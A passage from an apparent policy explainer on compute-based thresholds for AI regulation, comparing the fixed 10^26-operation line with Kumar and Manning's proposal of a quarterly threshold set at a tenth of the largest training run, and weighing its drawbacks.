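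The forecast looks worse for 10^26. Epoch AI knew of two models above that threshold in April 2025 and three in May 2026. Three is just inside the interval for the end of 2025, but the interval for the end of 2026 starts at twelve. Secrecy probably accounts for some of the gap. Developers also seem to have used more of their compute for things other than ever-larger training runs. GPT-5, for example, probably took less compute to train than the earlier GPT-4.5. The forecast assumes that training keeps a steady share of compute until 2027, and if that share fell sooner, fewer models would cross the threshold.

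Even an accurate count would still differ from the number of models with legal duties. Kumar and Manning point out that some models above the threshold are never available in the EU, and that the law might not treat every image or video generator as a general-purpose model. But their count also leaves out modified versions, some of which could bring their own duties.

### A line that moves with the frontier

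The last column of the table stays almost level because it uses a moving threshold. Kumar and Manning describe a scheme in which a regulator sets the threshold at the start of each quarter to a tenth of the largest training run to date. Extra duties apply to any model trained that quarter that exceeds the threshold. The regulator can expect roughly fifteen new models a year to exceed it, however fast the industry grows, although the intervals around that estimate are wide.

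A threshold set relative to the largest model's training compute would have covered at least one model that the state threshold would probably have missed, GPT-5. When President Biden chose 10^26 operations for the executive order in 2023, that was twice the compute of the year's largest model, which took about 5 × 10^25. By mid-2025 the speculative estimate for Grok 4 was 5 × 10^26. A threshold at a tenth of that would be 5 × 10^25, which is low enough to cover GPT-5.

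The method needs a reliable figure for the largest training run in the world, the figure developers are least willing to publish. If the Grok 4 estimate were double the true figure, the correct threshold would be 2.5 × 10^25, and some developers would have escaped the obligations because another developer kept its compute secret. A regulator could demand the figure from companies in its jurisdiction, but a Chinese developer with no business in the country might not answer.

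One company could also change the threshold for all its rivals. If a laboratory trained a model with 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would move to 5 × 10^26, and new models like those of the start-up and the distributed developer would no longer have extra duties, even though such models would be no safer than before. The change might even defeat the rule's own purpose, if the giant model was inefficient and no better than the others.

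A developer would also have trouble planning, because a training run might last longer than three months and the threshold could change before it finished. The law could apply the threshold in force on the day the run began, which would restore some of the certainty that makes compute attractive as a trigger.

Kumar and Manning think the choice between a fixed and a relative threshold depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier. Both probably matter. A relative threshold suits the search for new abilities, which are likely to appear first in models near the frontier. It does not suit abilities already known to be dangerous. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could help someone make a nerve agent, the next model of that size would need the same safeguards, however large other models had become.
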